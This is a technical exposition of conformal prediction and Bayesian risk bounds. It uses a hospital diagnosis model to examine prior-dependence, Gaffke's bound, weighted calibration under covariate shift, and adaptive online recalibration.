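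### Where prior knowledge enters

Snell and Griffiths state that their guarantee holds only if the deployment cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration cases and no loss exceeds B. They therefore advise monitoring for changes after deployment. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to some changes in the inputs.

They also warn that the bound may be much higher than the actual loss, because it assumes the worst curve. With nine losses of zero, for example, the whole 28.3% comes from assigning the maximum loss to every case beyond the last point. If the hospital could show that no loss exceeds 0.5, the bound would halve to 14.2%. Knowledge of B therefore tightens the new bound, as it does for conformal risk control and Hoeffding's inequality.

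The formula for L⁺ contains only the new losses and B, so it can't use other prior knowledge, although Snell and Griffiths present the difficulty of using such knowledge as a main weakness of frequentist methods. If the lists miss 7 of the 99 diagnoses, L⁺ is within the 10% target with a probability of 78%, almost the same as the 79% from a prior that treats every risk as equally likely. The colleague who also counted the earlier version's 100 scans reached 98%, which L⁺ can't reproduce because its formula leaves out those scans.

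Snell and Griffiths say that a specific prior over loss curves would give a tighter result, but they leave this to future work. Their experiments don't use an informative prior, so they don't show how much one would help or how much error a wrong one would cause. A hospital that wanted the bound to take the earlier scans into account would have to choose such a prior itself, and it could no longer rely on the argument that the bound is the same for every prior.

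## Does the Bayesian bound hold for every prior, or for every data distribution?

The Bayesian bound fails for many reasonable priors. Snell and Griffiths claim that a Bayesian who has seen the calibration losses must give at least 95% probability to the risk being at or below the 95% point of L⁺, under any prior that allows those losses. A frequentist version does hold for every distribution of losses, because the 95% point of L⁺ is at least as high as the true risk in at least 95% of calibration sets. Two researchers proved this in July 2026, and their theorem makes the new rule a valid frequentist method.

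### Priors that break the bound

The following example is not from a published paper, but you can check it with a calculator. Suppose hospital staff are 99% sure that a model misses 20% of diagnoses, and they spread the remaining 1% of their belief evenly over all miss rates from 0 to 100%. They then try the model on 20 scans, and it misses nothing.

1. A model that misses 20% of diagnoses gets through 20 scans without a miss with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or 1.15%.
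2. If all miss rates are equally likely, the average probability of 20 faultless scans is 1/21, or 4.76%.
3. Bayes' rule weights these two figures by the prior. The posterior probability of the 20% miss rate is (0.99 × 0.0115) / (0.99 × 0.0115 + 0.01 × 0.0476), or about 96%.

After 20 faultless cases, the 95% point of L⁺ is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139. According to the any-prior claim, the staff must give at least 95% probability to a risk of 13.9% or less, but they give it 3.8%.

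A prior of 99% is extreme, but weaker opinions also break the bound. In each row of this table, the rest of the prior is spread evenly over all miss rates:

| Prior probability of a 20% miss rate | Posterior probability that the risk is at most 13.9% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 77.0% |
| 99% | 3.8% |

The bound can also fail for someone whose prior comes from good evidence, such as the colleague who counts the earlier version's 4 misses in 100 scans as new data. If the new version misses none of the hospital's 99 scans, the 95% point of L⁺ is 3.0%. But the colleague gives only 71% probability to a risk of 3.0% or less, because the earlier version missed 4% of its scans.

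Snell and Griffiths do require the prior to give nonzero probability to the loss curves that pass through the observed losses, since otherwise the posterior would not be well defined. In their discussion, they describe such a prior as consistent with the calibration data. All the priors above meet this condition because they give some probability to every range of miss rates, including those close to zero.

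Requiring the prior to allow more loss curves would not rescue the claim. The staff could give their remaining 1% to any family of curves, however rich, and the 20% miss rate would still dominate the posterior unless the data favoured that family by a factor of about 100. Here the data favour the even spread by a factor of only 4. The claim would need a condition that limits how much probability the prior gives to bad models.

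When every loss is 0 or 1, the bound holds for any prior whose density, multiplied by 1 − r, never rises as the risk r rises. This is because L⁺ then has the same distribution as the posterior from a prior with density proportional to 1/(1 − r). That prior favours high risks so heavily that its total weight is infinite and it is not a true probability distribution. A uniform prior meets the condition, but a prior with a peak at 20%, or even at 4%, does not.

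### The step that fails

Snell and Griffiths's proof averages over the unknown positions of the calibration losses on the loss curve. For any given positions, it takes the highest curve that fits, which is sound under every prior. The proof then needs the probability of each set of positions given the observed losses, and for this its last step uses the uniform Dirichlet distribution of the gaps between positions.

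That distribution is correct before anyone has seen the losses. The gaps are then independent of the loss curve, so the same distribution applies to every model. But each observed loss depends on both the curve and the position, so the curve and the gaps are no longer independent once the losses are known. Similarly, two dice rolls are independent, but someone who learns that they total 7 can work out one from the other. Someone with prior beliefs about the curve therefore learns something about the gaps from the losses.

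If the model misses 20% of diagnoses, its successes fill the first 80% of the positions on the loss curve. The model made no errors on the 20 scans, so they must all come from that part, and the last gap must be at least 20% long. Under the uniform Dirichlet distribution, a gap that long has a probability of only 1.15%, but staff who are 96% sure of the 20% miss rate have to be at least 96% sure that the gap is that long.

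The statistician Ronald Fisher reasoned the same way in his fiducial argument of 1930. Suppose a scale has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Before the weighing, the reading has a 95% chance of being within 1.96 kg of the true weight, whatever that weight is. The scale then reads 70 kg. By the fiducial argument, the true weight then has a 95% probability of lying between 68.04 and 71.96 kg. Someone who weighed the same object yesterday on a much better scale and got 67 kg would disagree. The 95% describes readings in general, and it applies to this reading only for a person with no other information about the weight.

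Datta and colleagues trace conformal prediction to this tradition, which runs from Fisher through Arthur Dempster to Hill. L⁺ has an especially close link to Hill's rule, under which the next loss is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 intervals that the observed losses mark out. The rule would follow if the gaps still had the uniform Dirichlet distribution after the hospital had seen its losses. Datta and colleagues show that no ordinary probability model for exchangeable values can produce Hill's rule, so when losses vary continuously, no ordinary prior makes the last step of the proof exactly right. A prior can still satisfy the inequality Snell and Griffiths want, but whether it does depends on the prior and the data.

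### An older bound with the same formula

In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a test for the mean of nonnegative data and conjectured that it was valid. In *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) defined an upper limit for the mean of data between 0 and 1. They sort the data, append a 1, weight the values by the gaps between uniform random points and take a high quantile of the result. When B = 1, this limit is the β-quantile of L⁺. They conjectured that the limit holds for every bounded distribution, sample size and confidence level.

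Ming and colleagues, in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, show that this limit equals the one from Gaffke's test. Snell and Griffiths cite neither of the earlier papers, and Ming and colleagues do not mention Snell and Griffiths. Comparing the formulas shows the connection, but nobody seems to have stated it in print.

Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved Gaffke's conjecture. Their theorem concerns independent random quantities X₁, …, Xₙ that are never negative and have means of at most 1. Let D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ be gaps from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, and define

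K(x) = P(D₁x₁ + D₂x₂ + … + Dₙxₙ ≤ 1),

where the probability is over the random gaps and the data x are held fixed. The theorem states that P(K(X) ≤ a) ≤ a for every a between 0 and 1. In other words, K is a p-value: if the means really are at most 1, a value of 0.05 or less turns up in at most 5% of samples.

A substitution turns this into a statement about L⁺. Let R be the true risk at a threshold fixed in advance, and suppose R < B.

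1. Set Xᵢ = (B − ℓᵢ)/(B − R), where ℓᵢ is the loss on calibration case i. This is never negative, because no loss exceeds B, and its mean is 1.
2. Put these values into the formula for K. Since the gaps add up to 1, the weighted sum is at most 1 exactly when L⁺ is at least R. K is therefore the probability that L⁺ is at least R, given the observed losses.
3. If the β-quantile of L⁺ is at or below R, then K is at most 1 − β. By the theorem, this happens in at most a share 1 − β of calibration sets.

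So the β-quantile of L⁺ exceeds the true risk with probability at least β over the draw of the calibration set. The argument uses the losses' independence, their known maximum B and their common mean. The losses don't need the same distribution, so half the scans could come from a machine that causes many small errors and half from one that causes a few large ones, as long as the average loss is the same on both.

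The theorem is compatible with the failed test. If a model misses 20% of diagnoses, the 95% bound from 20 scans falls below 20% only when there are no misses, since a single miss raises it to 21.6%. The probability of no misses is 1.15%, well within the permitted 5%. The frequentist guarantee allows these rare sets of scans. Staff who are nearly sure that the miss rate is 20% recognise that they probably have one of these sets, and they would have to ignore what they know to accept the any-prior claim.

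This weakens Snell and Griffiths's case against frequentist guarantees, because the guarantee proved for their own rule is about the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

When every loss is 0 or 1, the bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which has been known to be valid since 1934. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) uses L⁺ only for such losses, to limit how often prediction sets miss the answer, so it could have relied on the older result. The new theorem matters for losses that can fall between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a polyp that a model misses. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021), Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller looked for tight bounds that they could prove for such data while Gaffke's conjecture was still open.

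### From a fixed threshold to the chosen one

The theorem covers a threshold that the hospital fixes before looking at the data, but Snell and Griffiths's rule uses the data to choose the smallest threshold that passes. The argument about λ* that Bates and colleagues use for risk-controlling prediction sets extends the guarantee to this rule. It requires an upper bound that is valid at the single threshold λ*, and the theorem shows that the β-quantile of L⁺ is such a bound.

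Their method also requires the bound to stay below α at every more cautious threshold. L⁺ meets this requirement if no loss rises with λ, because then none of the sorted losses rises either, and so the quantile cannot rise. The new rule is therefore a risk-controlling prediction set with Gaffke's bound in place of Hoeffding's. If the cases are independent, α is fixed in advance and the usual minor continuity conditions hold, then at β = 95% the risk at the chosen threshold exceeds α in at most 5% of calibration sets.

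This explains why the new rule did well in Snell and Griffiths's experiments, which measured the frequentist property that Vlassis and Thomas later proved.

The theorem also leads to a new result about conformal risk control, which compares the mean of L⁺ with the target. *On Feige's conjecture* (2026) builds on the theorem, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, to prove Feige's conjecture. The conjecture is that if n independent nonnegative quantities each have a mean of 1, their sum is less than n + 1 with a probability of at least (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. With the substitution above, the sum reaches n + 1 exactly when the mean of L⁺ is at or below the true risk. By the same argument about λ*, conformal risk control exceeds its target in at most 63% of calibration sets of 99, whatever the loss distribution. The figure for the diagnosis lists was 46%. According to *Sharp small-deviation inequalities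 for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* (2026), Egozcue and Fuentes García had already proved the conjecture for identically distributed quantities, which is the only case the hospital needs.

### How tight is the bound?

A valid bound is useful only if it is close to the risk. Ming and colleagues prove that, at a fixed confidence level and with a large sample, Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal approximation, which has no guarantee in finite samples. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average width of the 95% interval in their simulations was 0.122 with 100 cases and 0.0367 with 1,000. The normal approximation with the true standard deviation gives 0.113 and 0.0358. The guarantee therefore makes the interval about 8% wider with 100 cases and under 3% wider with 1,000.

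They also study confidence levels that approach 100% as the sample grows, either slowly or exponentially fast. In both cases, Gaffke's interval is, to a first approximation, as narrow as a valid interval can be. They know of no other interval that is efficient in all three senses.

For partial losses, the main alternative is the betting bound that Bates and colleagues recommend, which adapts to the variance of the data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2023), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out that Hoeffding's bound is loose when the data vary little, because its margin does not depend on the variance.

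In a simple version of the betting bound, the imaginary gambler stakes the same fraction λ of the current fortune on every case, and the analyst picks the best fraction afterwards. With Xᵢ as before, but with a candidate risk r in place of R, the gambler's final fortune is the largest value of

(1 − λ + λX₁)(1 − λ + λX₂) … (1 − λ + λXₙ) for λ between 0 and 1.

The bound rules out r if this fortune reaches 20 times the starting amount. Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than the one from this game, which Gaffke knew in 2005. His bound is therefore never looser than the betting bound, and the two bounds are equal when all the losses are equal. For losses of 0 or 1, the betting bound is the tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, so a hospital with 4 misses in 99 scans would meet a 10% target with Gaffke's bound but not with the betting bound.

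The theorem doesn't cover versions in which the gambler changes the stake from case to case, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas propose. For these the evidence is experimental. Abraham, in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared intervals for data that take only the values 0, ½ and 1. He tried 3,321 distributions and calculated each interval's coverage by going through every possible sample, so the figures contain almost no simulation error. These are some of his results for two-sided 95% intervals:

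| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Average width, n = 10 | Average width, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.963 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 0.982 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 0.992 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 0.992 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Student's t | 0.118 | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.234 |

Anderson's interval dates from 1969 and is never wider than Hoeffding's. With 10 cases, Gaffke's interval is 20% shorter than the betting interval and 35% shorter than Hoeffding's. Snell and Griffiths didn't compare their rule with a betting bound. Judging by Abraham's figures, their rule would probably be tighter, but by a smaller margin than against Hoeffding's. Ming and colleagues also found Gaffke's interval the shortest of five methods on five distributions, though they averaged over only five repetitions.

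Abraham also provides software that computes the bound in under a millisecond when the data can take only a few known values. A hospital could use this software by rounding each polyp loss up to the next whole percentage point. Rounding up can only raise the bound, so the guarantee still holds, and the hospital avoids the random error of simulating L⁺ with 1,000 draws.

### Room for improvement

Ming and colleagues prove that Gaffke's interval is inadmissible, which means that another valid interval is never wider and is sometimes narrower. They construct such an interval for every sample size of two or more. With three or more cases, their 95% version can lower an upper limit only if that limit is above 98%, so it makes no difference to a hospital with a 10% target. They conclude that the known improvements are mainly of theoretical interest.

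Every bound ranks the possible samples, from those that give a low limit to those that give a high one. In *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) prove that no valid bound with the same ranking as Gaffke's can be tighter, so any improvement has to rank some samples differently. Their theorem assumes nonnegative data with no upper limit. Applied to B minus the loss, it covers losses that have a maximum but no minimum. A polyp loss can't fall below zero, which might allow a slightly tighter bound.

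The guarantee can also be conservative in small samples. In simulations with 30 cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, Ming and colleagues found that Gaffke's test wrongly rejected a true hypothesis in 1.6% to 2.8% of samples, depending on the distribution. In Snell and Griffiths's artificial experiment, which used only 10 cases, the failure rate was even lower, at about 0.1% or less.

### What a real prior does to coverage

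In Abraham's comparison, the narrowest interval with 30 cases is an ordinary Bayesian one. It uses the Jeffreys prior, a common default that here gives extra weight to distributions in which some of the three values are rare. The interval's lowest coverage is zero at every sample size he tried.

If every case has a loss of 0, the true mean is 0. The Bayesian interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, so its lower end is always above 0 and the interval never contains the true mean. More data shortens the interval but doesn't change this.

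The upper end can also be too low more often than permitted, which matters even to a hospital that needs only an upper limit. After 99 scans without a miss, the one-sided 95% limit from the Jeffreys prior is 1.9%, compared with 3.0% from L⁺. A model that misses slightly more than 1.9% of diagnoses would have no misses in about 15% of calibration sets of this size, three times the permitted 5%.

A Bayesian can reply that the limit is meant to be right 95% of the time on average over models whose miss rates follow the Jeffreys prior, not for every data distribution. A hospital is therefore justified in using 1.9% instead of 3.0% only if it has good reason to think that its model comes from such a population.

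## What if deployment inputs differ from the calibration inputs?

A hospital can correct its guarantee for a change in the mix of scans if it knows how much more or less common each kind of scan has become. The correction reduces the effective size of its calibration set. If the hospital doesn't know how the mix has changed, it needs either a limit on the size of the change or a steady supply of correct diagnoses after deployment.

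Suppose the hospital has 100 calibration scans, 80 taken by day and 20 by night, but 80% of scans in deployment will be taken at night. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the lists miss 5% of diagnoses on day scans and 30% on night scans, so the overall miss rate rises from 10% in calibration to 25% in deployment.

This is an example of covariate shift. The frequency of each kind of input changes, but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not, so a night scan with a given appearance is as likely to show a fracture as before. Datta and colleagues mention new markets, different sensors and policy changes as typical causes. They point out that the original calibration is still valid for the old population but may not carry over to the new one.

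The likelihood ratio w(x) is the frequency of input x in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration population. It is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for day scans and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for night scans.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Ryan Tibshirani and three colleagues introduced a weighted form of conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The method has five steps when the model is already trained.

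1. Give each calibration scan its likelihood ratio as a weight.
2. Give the new patient's scan its own weight, w(x), and treat its conformity score as infinite, because nobody knows the correct diagnosis yet.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Sort the scans by conformity score and add up their weights from the lowest score. The threshold is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.
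5. Build the new patient's list from this threshold as usual.

The 100 calibration weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100. A new night scan brings the total to 104. The scans above the threshold, including the new one, may make up at most a tenth of that, or 10.4. The new scan uses 4, which leaves 6.4 for the calibration scans. The lists may therefore miss one night scan and nine day scans, with a total weight of 6.25, but not two night scans. For a new day scan, the same calculation leaves 9.775, so the lists may miss two night scans and seven day scans. The threshold therefore depends on the patient. Without weights, the lists could miss any nine calibration scans.

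The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose someone has all 101 scans but doesn't know which one belongs to the new patient. If the scans were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Here the probability is proportional to the scan's weight, so each night scan is 16 times as likely as each day scan. The new score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest scores whose weights add up to at least 90% of the total. Treating the new score as infinite can't lower the threshold, so the guarantee holds. Like the unweighted guarantee, it holds on average over calibration sets and new patients.

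Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so weights of 1 and 16 would give the same lists. There is no general limit on how cautious the lists can become, because a single scan may carry a large share of the weight.

### The effective sample size

After weighting, 80% of the hospital's evidence comes from 20 night scans. A common rule of thumb for the remaining amount of information is the effective sample size,

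n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For the hospital this is 100² / (80 × 0.0625 + 20 × 16) = 10,000/325, or about 31. If the miss rate is the same by day and by night, 31 scans from the new mix would give about as precise an estimate of it as these 100 scans do. After split conformal calibration on unweighted scans, the standard deviation of the miss rate across calibration sets is 5.1 percentage points with 31 scans and 3.0 with 100.

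*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tests this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary split conformal intervals contained the true value in 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split. This spread closely matched that of the unweighted method on an unshifted sample as large as the weighted sample's effective size.

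Weighting can't make up for missing calibration data. If the hospital had calibrated only on day scans, the likelihood ratio for night scans would be infinite. Having too few night scans can also make lists useless. If the calibration weights total 100 and the target error rate is 10%, any patient whose weight exceeds 11.1 gets a list of the whole catalogue.

With only two groups, the hospital could instead calibrate day and night scans separately, without a likelihood ratio. Weighting is more useful when the inputs differ in many ways at once, or along a continuous scale such as age.

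### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

Sometimes an administrative figure is enough to compute the weights. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* describes a hospital A that has labelled data and a hospital B that wants predictions without revealing a sensitive attribute, such as sex, for each patient. If the two hospitals' patients differ only in the proportion of each sex, A can compute the weights after B reports just its overall proportions.

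Otherwise the team can estimate the ratio from unlabelled deployment inputs by training a classifier to tell deployment scans from calibration scans. If the classifier gives scan x a probability p of coming from deployment, then p/(1 − p) estimates w(x) up to a constant factor, which cancels out.

In the aerofoil test, weights estimated by logistic regression and by random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. But the inputs had only five dimensions, and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, until the researchers capped the probabilities at 0.99. Estimating the weights for whole images is much harder. Errors in the weights can void the guarantee, even if the population hasn't changed.

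Other methods use similar weights. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with the version for label shift, in which diagnoses become more or less common while each disease still looks the same, as in an outbreak. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies likelihood-ratio weights to a method that sets its error level after receiving the new input.

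### Weighted risk control

For partial losses, such as the share of a polyp that the model misses, Angelopoulos and colleagues put the same weights into conformal risk control. For a new patient with input x, the hospital uses the smallest λ for which

(w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

If the weights are right, the expected loss in deployment is at most α. When every loss is 0 or 1, the method is the same as weighted conformal prediction.

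If the ratio has a known maximum, the hospital can instead use one threshold for everyone by multiplying each loss by its weight and applying the ordinary rule to the products. The largest possible product in the example is 4, so the weighted calibration losses may total at most 0.1 × 101 − 4 = 6.1. This version also works when the relationship between input and answer changes, provided the hospital knows the ratio for each combination of input and answer, which few hospitals would.

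Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the case of an estimated ratio to future work. Their guarantee also does not cover how often a single deployment exceeds the target.

### A posterior for the deployed risk

Lou and Luo address both gaps in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*. They start with a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over probability distributions. To specify one, an analyst supplies a guess at the distribution and the number of observations that the guess counts as. Lou and Luo let this number shrink to zero, so the guess has no influence. The resulting posterior, known as the Bayesian bootstrap, consists of the calibration cases with random weights.

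To get from the calibration population to the deployment population, they multiply the random weights by the likelihood ratios.

1. For each calibration case i, draw a random number Eᵢ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and multiply it by wᵢ.
2. Add an imaginary case with the maximum loss B. Its weight is another exponential number, E₀, times w̄, the average likelihood ratio of deployment inputs. For the hospital, w̄ = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.25.
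3. Calculate the weighted average loss, which is one plausible value of the deployed risk:

L⁺_w = (w₁E₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙEₙℓₙ + w̄E₀B) / (w₁E₁ + … + wₙEₙ + w̄E₀).

4. Repeat this many times, and choose the smallest threshold at which at least a share β of the values are within the target.

With equal weights, L⁺_w equals Snell and Griffiths's L⁺. For a 10% target at 95% confidence, the equal-weight rule allows the hospital at most 4 misses in 100 scans, while the weighted rule allows at most two missed day scans and no missed night scans.

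Lou and Luo claim that the resulting probability holds under every prior. This can't be true in general, because with equal weights it is the same claim Snell and Griffiths make, which fails for many reasonable priors.

The proof of Gaffke's conjecture doesn't cover the weighted rule as it stands, but it would after a small change. Suppose the hospital knows the ratio exactly and gives the imaginary case the largest possible weight, w_max = 4, instead of the average of 3.25. If R is the deployed risk, the quantities Xᵢ = 1 − wᵢ(ℓᵢ − R)/(w_max(B − R)) are never negative and have a mean of 1, as the theorem requires. The same steps as for L⁺ then show that the 95% bound is at least R in at least 95% of calibration sets. This change is not in Lou and Luo's paper, and it makes the bound much looser in small samples. Even if the lists missed nothing in the 100 scans, the probability of being within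 the target would be only 93%, so the hospital could not certify any useful threshold.

### What the certificate covers

Lou and Luo also prove a frequentist result that assumes no prior, which they call a two-sided deployment certificate. With a stated probability over calibration sets, the deployed risk exceeds α by at most B times the sum of three terms:

- the weight error multiplied by the score dependence;
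- the change in the relation of input to answer;
- a margin for sampling error.

The weight error is the average gap between the estimated and true likelihood ratios. The score dependence is half the largest difference in risk between inputs at the same threshold. If the hospital ignores the shift and gives every scan a weight of 1, the weight error is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2. With miss rates of 5% by day and 30% by night, half the difference is 12.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives 15 points, which is how far the deployed miss rate of 25% exceeds the target. The certificate uses the largest difference at any threshold, so its figure may be higher.

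Because the two factors multiply, the hospital needs only one of them to be small. It can achieve this with either accurate weights or a conformity score whose miss rate is about the same on every kind of scan.

The certificate also limits how far the risk can fall below α. This lower bound subtracts the same three terms, as well as the largest single weight and the extra caution of the Bayesian threshold. The hospital can calculate the last two exactly.

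The remaining terms are harder to check. The hospital can't measure the weight error without knowing the true ratio, and it can't tell from unlabelled scans whether the relation between input and answer has changed. If a new disease looks like an old one on a scan, the deployment images may look normal even though the model's diagnoses are wrong. The hospital can detect this only by comparing the model's diagnoses with correct ones for some deployment cases.

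The margin for sampling error is also very wide. With weights of up to 4 and 95% confidence, the explicit margin that Lou and Luo prove exceeds 100 percentage points for 100 scans and is still about 20 points for 10,000. They describe a tighter version based on the effective sample size, but the evidence that the method comes near a 5% failure rate is experimental.

### More data can make the failure rate worse

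Lou and Luo compared four rules on shifted data. Two ignore the shift: Snell and Griffiths's rule, and risk-controlling prediction sets with a tighter Hoeffding-type bound. The other two, weighted risk control and the weighted Bayesian rule, account for it with estimated ratios. The table gives the share of trials in which the deployed risk exceeded the target. That share should be at most 5% for every rule except weighted risk control. The target risk was 40% for the artificial labels and 10% elsewhere.

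| Test | Snell and Griffiths | Risk-controlling sets | Weighted risk control | Weighted Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial regression, 200 cases | 92.3% | 85.2% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Artificial labels, 10 cases | 28.2% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Artificial labels, 250 cases | 100% | 100% | 43.7% | 7.9% |
| Wealth from satellite images | 29.0% | 26.4% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Images of clothing | 100% | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

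With the artificial labels, both rules that ignore the shift failed more often as the calibration set grew. With a small calibration set, a rule must leave a wide margin, which may be enough to cover the error caused by the shift. More data shrinks the margin but leaves the bias unchanged, so the rule estimates risk more precisely for the calibration population, not the deployment population. A hospital using such a rule would make failure more likely by collecting more old scans.

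With 10 cases, the weighted Bayesian rule found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials, which makes its 0.0% less impressive. The effective sample size was about 7. Under a stronger shift, the rule certified nothing in any trial with up to 100 cases. Certifying nothing is the right response to too little evidence, but it would leave a hospital without a usable model.

In the regression test, the rule's intervals averaged 13.4 units long, 26% longer than the shortest interval that meets the target. When Lou and Luo gave the rule the true ratio instead of an estimate, it failed in 6.7% of trials (confidence interval 6.2% to 7.2%), so even exact weights don't guarantee a 5% failure rate.

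The satellite test is the most realistic of these tests because it used real differences between countries. However, Lou and Luo included only the 747 of 2,600 splits in which the calibration and deployment images overlapped enough, so the 1.6% applies to moderate shifts.

An estimated ratio can be wrong without any diagnostic giving a warning, as happened with the clothing images. The classifier behind the 6.5% result received the model's output probabilities and summaries of the model's uncertainty. When the classifier received only the probabilities, it couldn't represent the shift, so its weights were too nearly equal and the failure rate rose to 28.0%. The effective sample size was still about 80% of the actual size. A high effective sample size is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, though a low one is a reason to worry.

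### Limits for every shift within a stated distance

Lou and Luo cite a proof by Qiu and colleagues that prediction sets with a strict guarantee under an unknown covariate shift are necessarily uninformative. A hospital that doesn't know the ratio must therefore use some other knowledge or accept a weaker guarantee.

We might know a limit on the size of the shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method by Cauchois and colleagues that is valid for every deployment distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The method replaces the target error rate α with a stricter one that is safe for the worst distribution within that distance.

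Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most 5 percentage points, the miss rate can rise by at most 5 points, so the hospital can calibrate for 5% and still meet its 10% target. With 99 scans, it would use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This adjustment protects against changes in how answers depend on inputs as well as changes in the inputs.

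But the hospital has to get the distance from another source, because old calibration scans contain no information about it. A stricter target also can't protect against large shifts, such as the 60-point distance in the day and night example, where the share of night scans rises from 20% to 80%. Weighting handles that shift because the hospital knows its direction as well as its size. The hospital could do better with a limit on how much the distribution of conformity scores changes, since only the scores affect the miss rate.

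### Giving old cases less weight

A hospital may know only that recent scans are a better guide than old ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets a team choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, such as 0.99 for the latest scan, 0.99² for the one before and so on. The weights reflect how much the team trusts each case and are not estimates of a likelihood ratio.

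If the scans are independent, coverage falls short of its target by at most

2(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of scan i and the new scan. The bound grows with the departure from exchangeability and is zero if there is none. Unlike a wrong likelihood ratio, a poor choice of fixed weights therefore can't break the guarantee when the population hasn't changed.

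Suppose the population drifts by at most ε with each scan and each scan's weight is ρ times the next scan's. Barber and colleagues show that coverage then falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), however long the record. With ε = 0.01 percentage points and ρ = 0.99, this bound is 2 percentage points. With equal weights and 10,000 scans, it would be 100 percentage points. However, weighting with ρ = 0.99 limits the effective sample size to at most 199.

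After a sudden change, such as a new scanner, the loss is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of scans since the change. With ρ = 0.99, the bound is 37 percentage points after 100 scans and 5 points after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 records of Australian electricity use, with a 90% target. Coverage was 85.2% with equal weights and 89.0% with weights based on ρ = 0.99. When they shuffled the records to remove any drift, coverage was 89.9% and 90.8%, respectively. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to more general losses.

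The hospital can choose sensible weights from a rough idea of how its population changes. But to calculate the bound, it must assume a value for ε, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether data can show that the loss of coverage is small.

### Adjusting the threshold after each patient

If correct diagnoses arrive after deployment, the hospital can use them to adjust its lists. Gibbs and Candès do this with adaptive conformal inference. The method keeps a working error level, αₜ, and calibrates the list for patient t as if αₜ were the target. It then updates the level:

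αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the list missed the diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. One miss therefore balances nine hits.

The proof needs no assumption about the patients. If the working level falls below 0, the list contains the whole catalogue, so it can't miss and the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the list is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step changes it by γ times the difference between the target and the outcome, so the sum of these differences also stays within fixed limits. For the hospital, the number of misses among T patients never differs from 0.1T by more than 181.

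This is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 points after 10,000, so the guarantee is slow to become useful. It also limits only the overall frequency of misses, so a method could satisfy it by returning the whole catalogue to nine of every ten patients and an empty list to the tenth. Because the method reacts to misses, some patients will get poor lists after a sudden change, before the threshold has adjusted.

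In Gibbs and Candès's tests on stock prices, the method kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. This held even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when using a fixed error level failed badly. The method suits stock prices because the correct answer arrives every day. It would be harder to use in a hospital, which may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis and never gets one for some patients.

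Small step sizes adapt slowly and large ones can make coverage oscillate, according to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025). *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) tunes the step size automatically, so the team doesn't have to know the size of the shift in advance.

A tight long-run limit also has a drawback if the population never changes. After a million patients, even a threshold with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would typically be about 300 misses away from the expected 100,000 through chance alone. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 keeps the difference within 181, but only by continually moving the threshold away from the best value.

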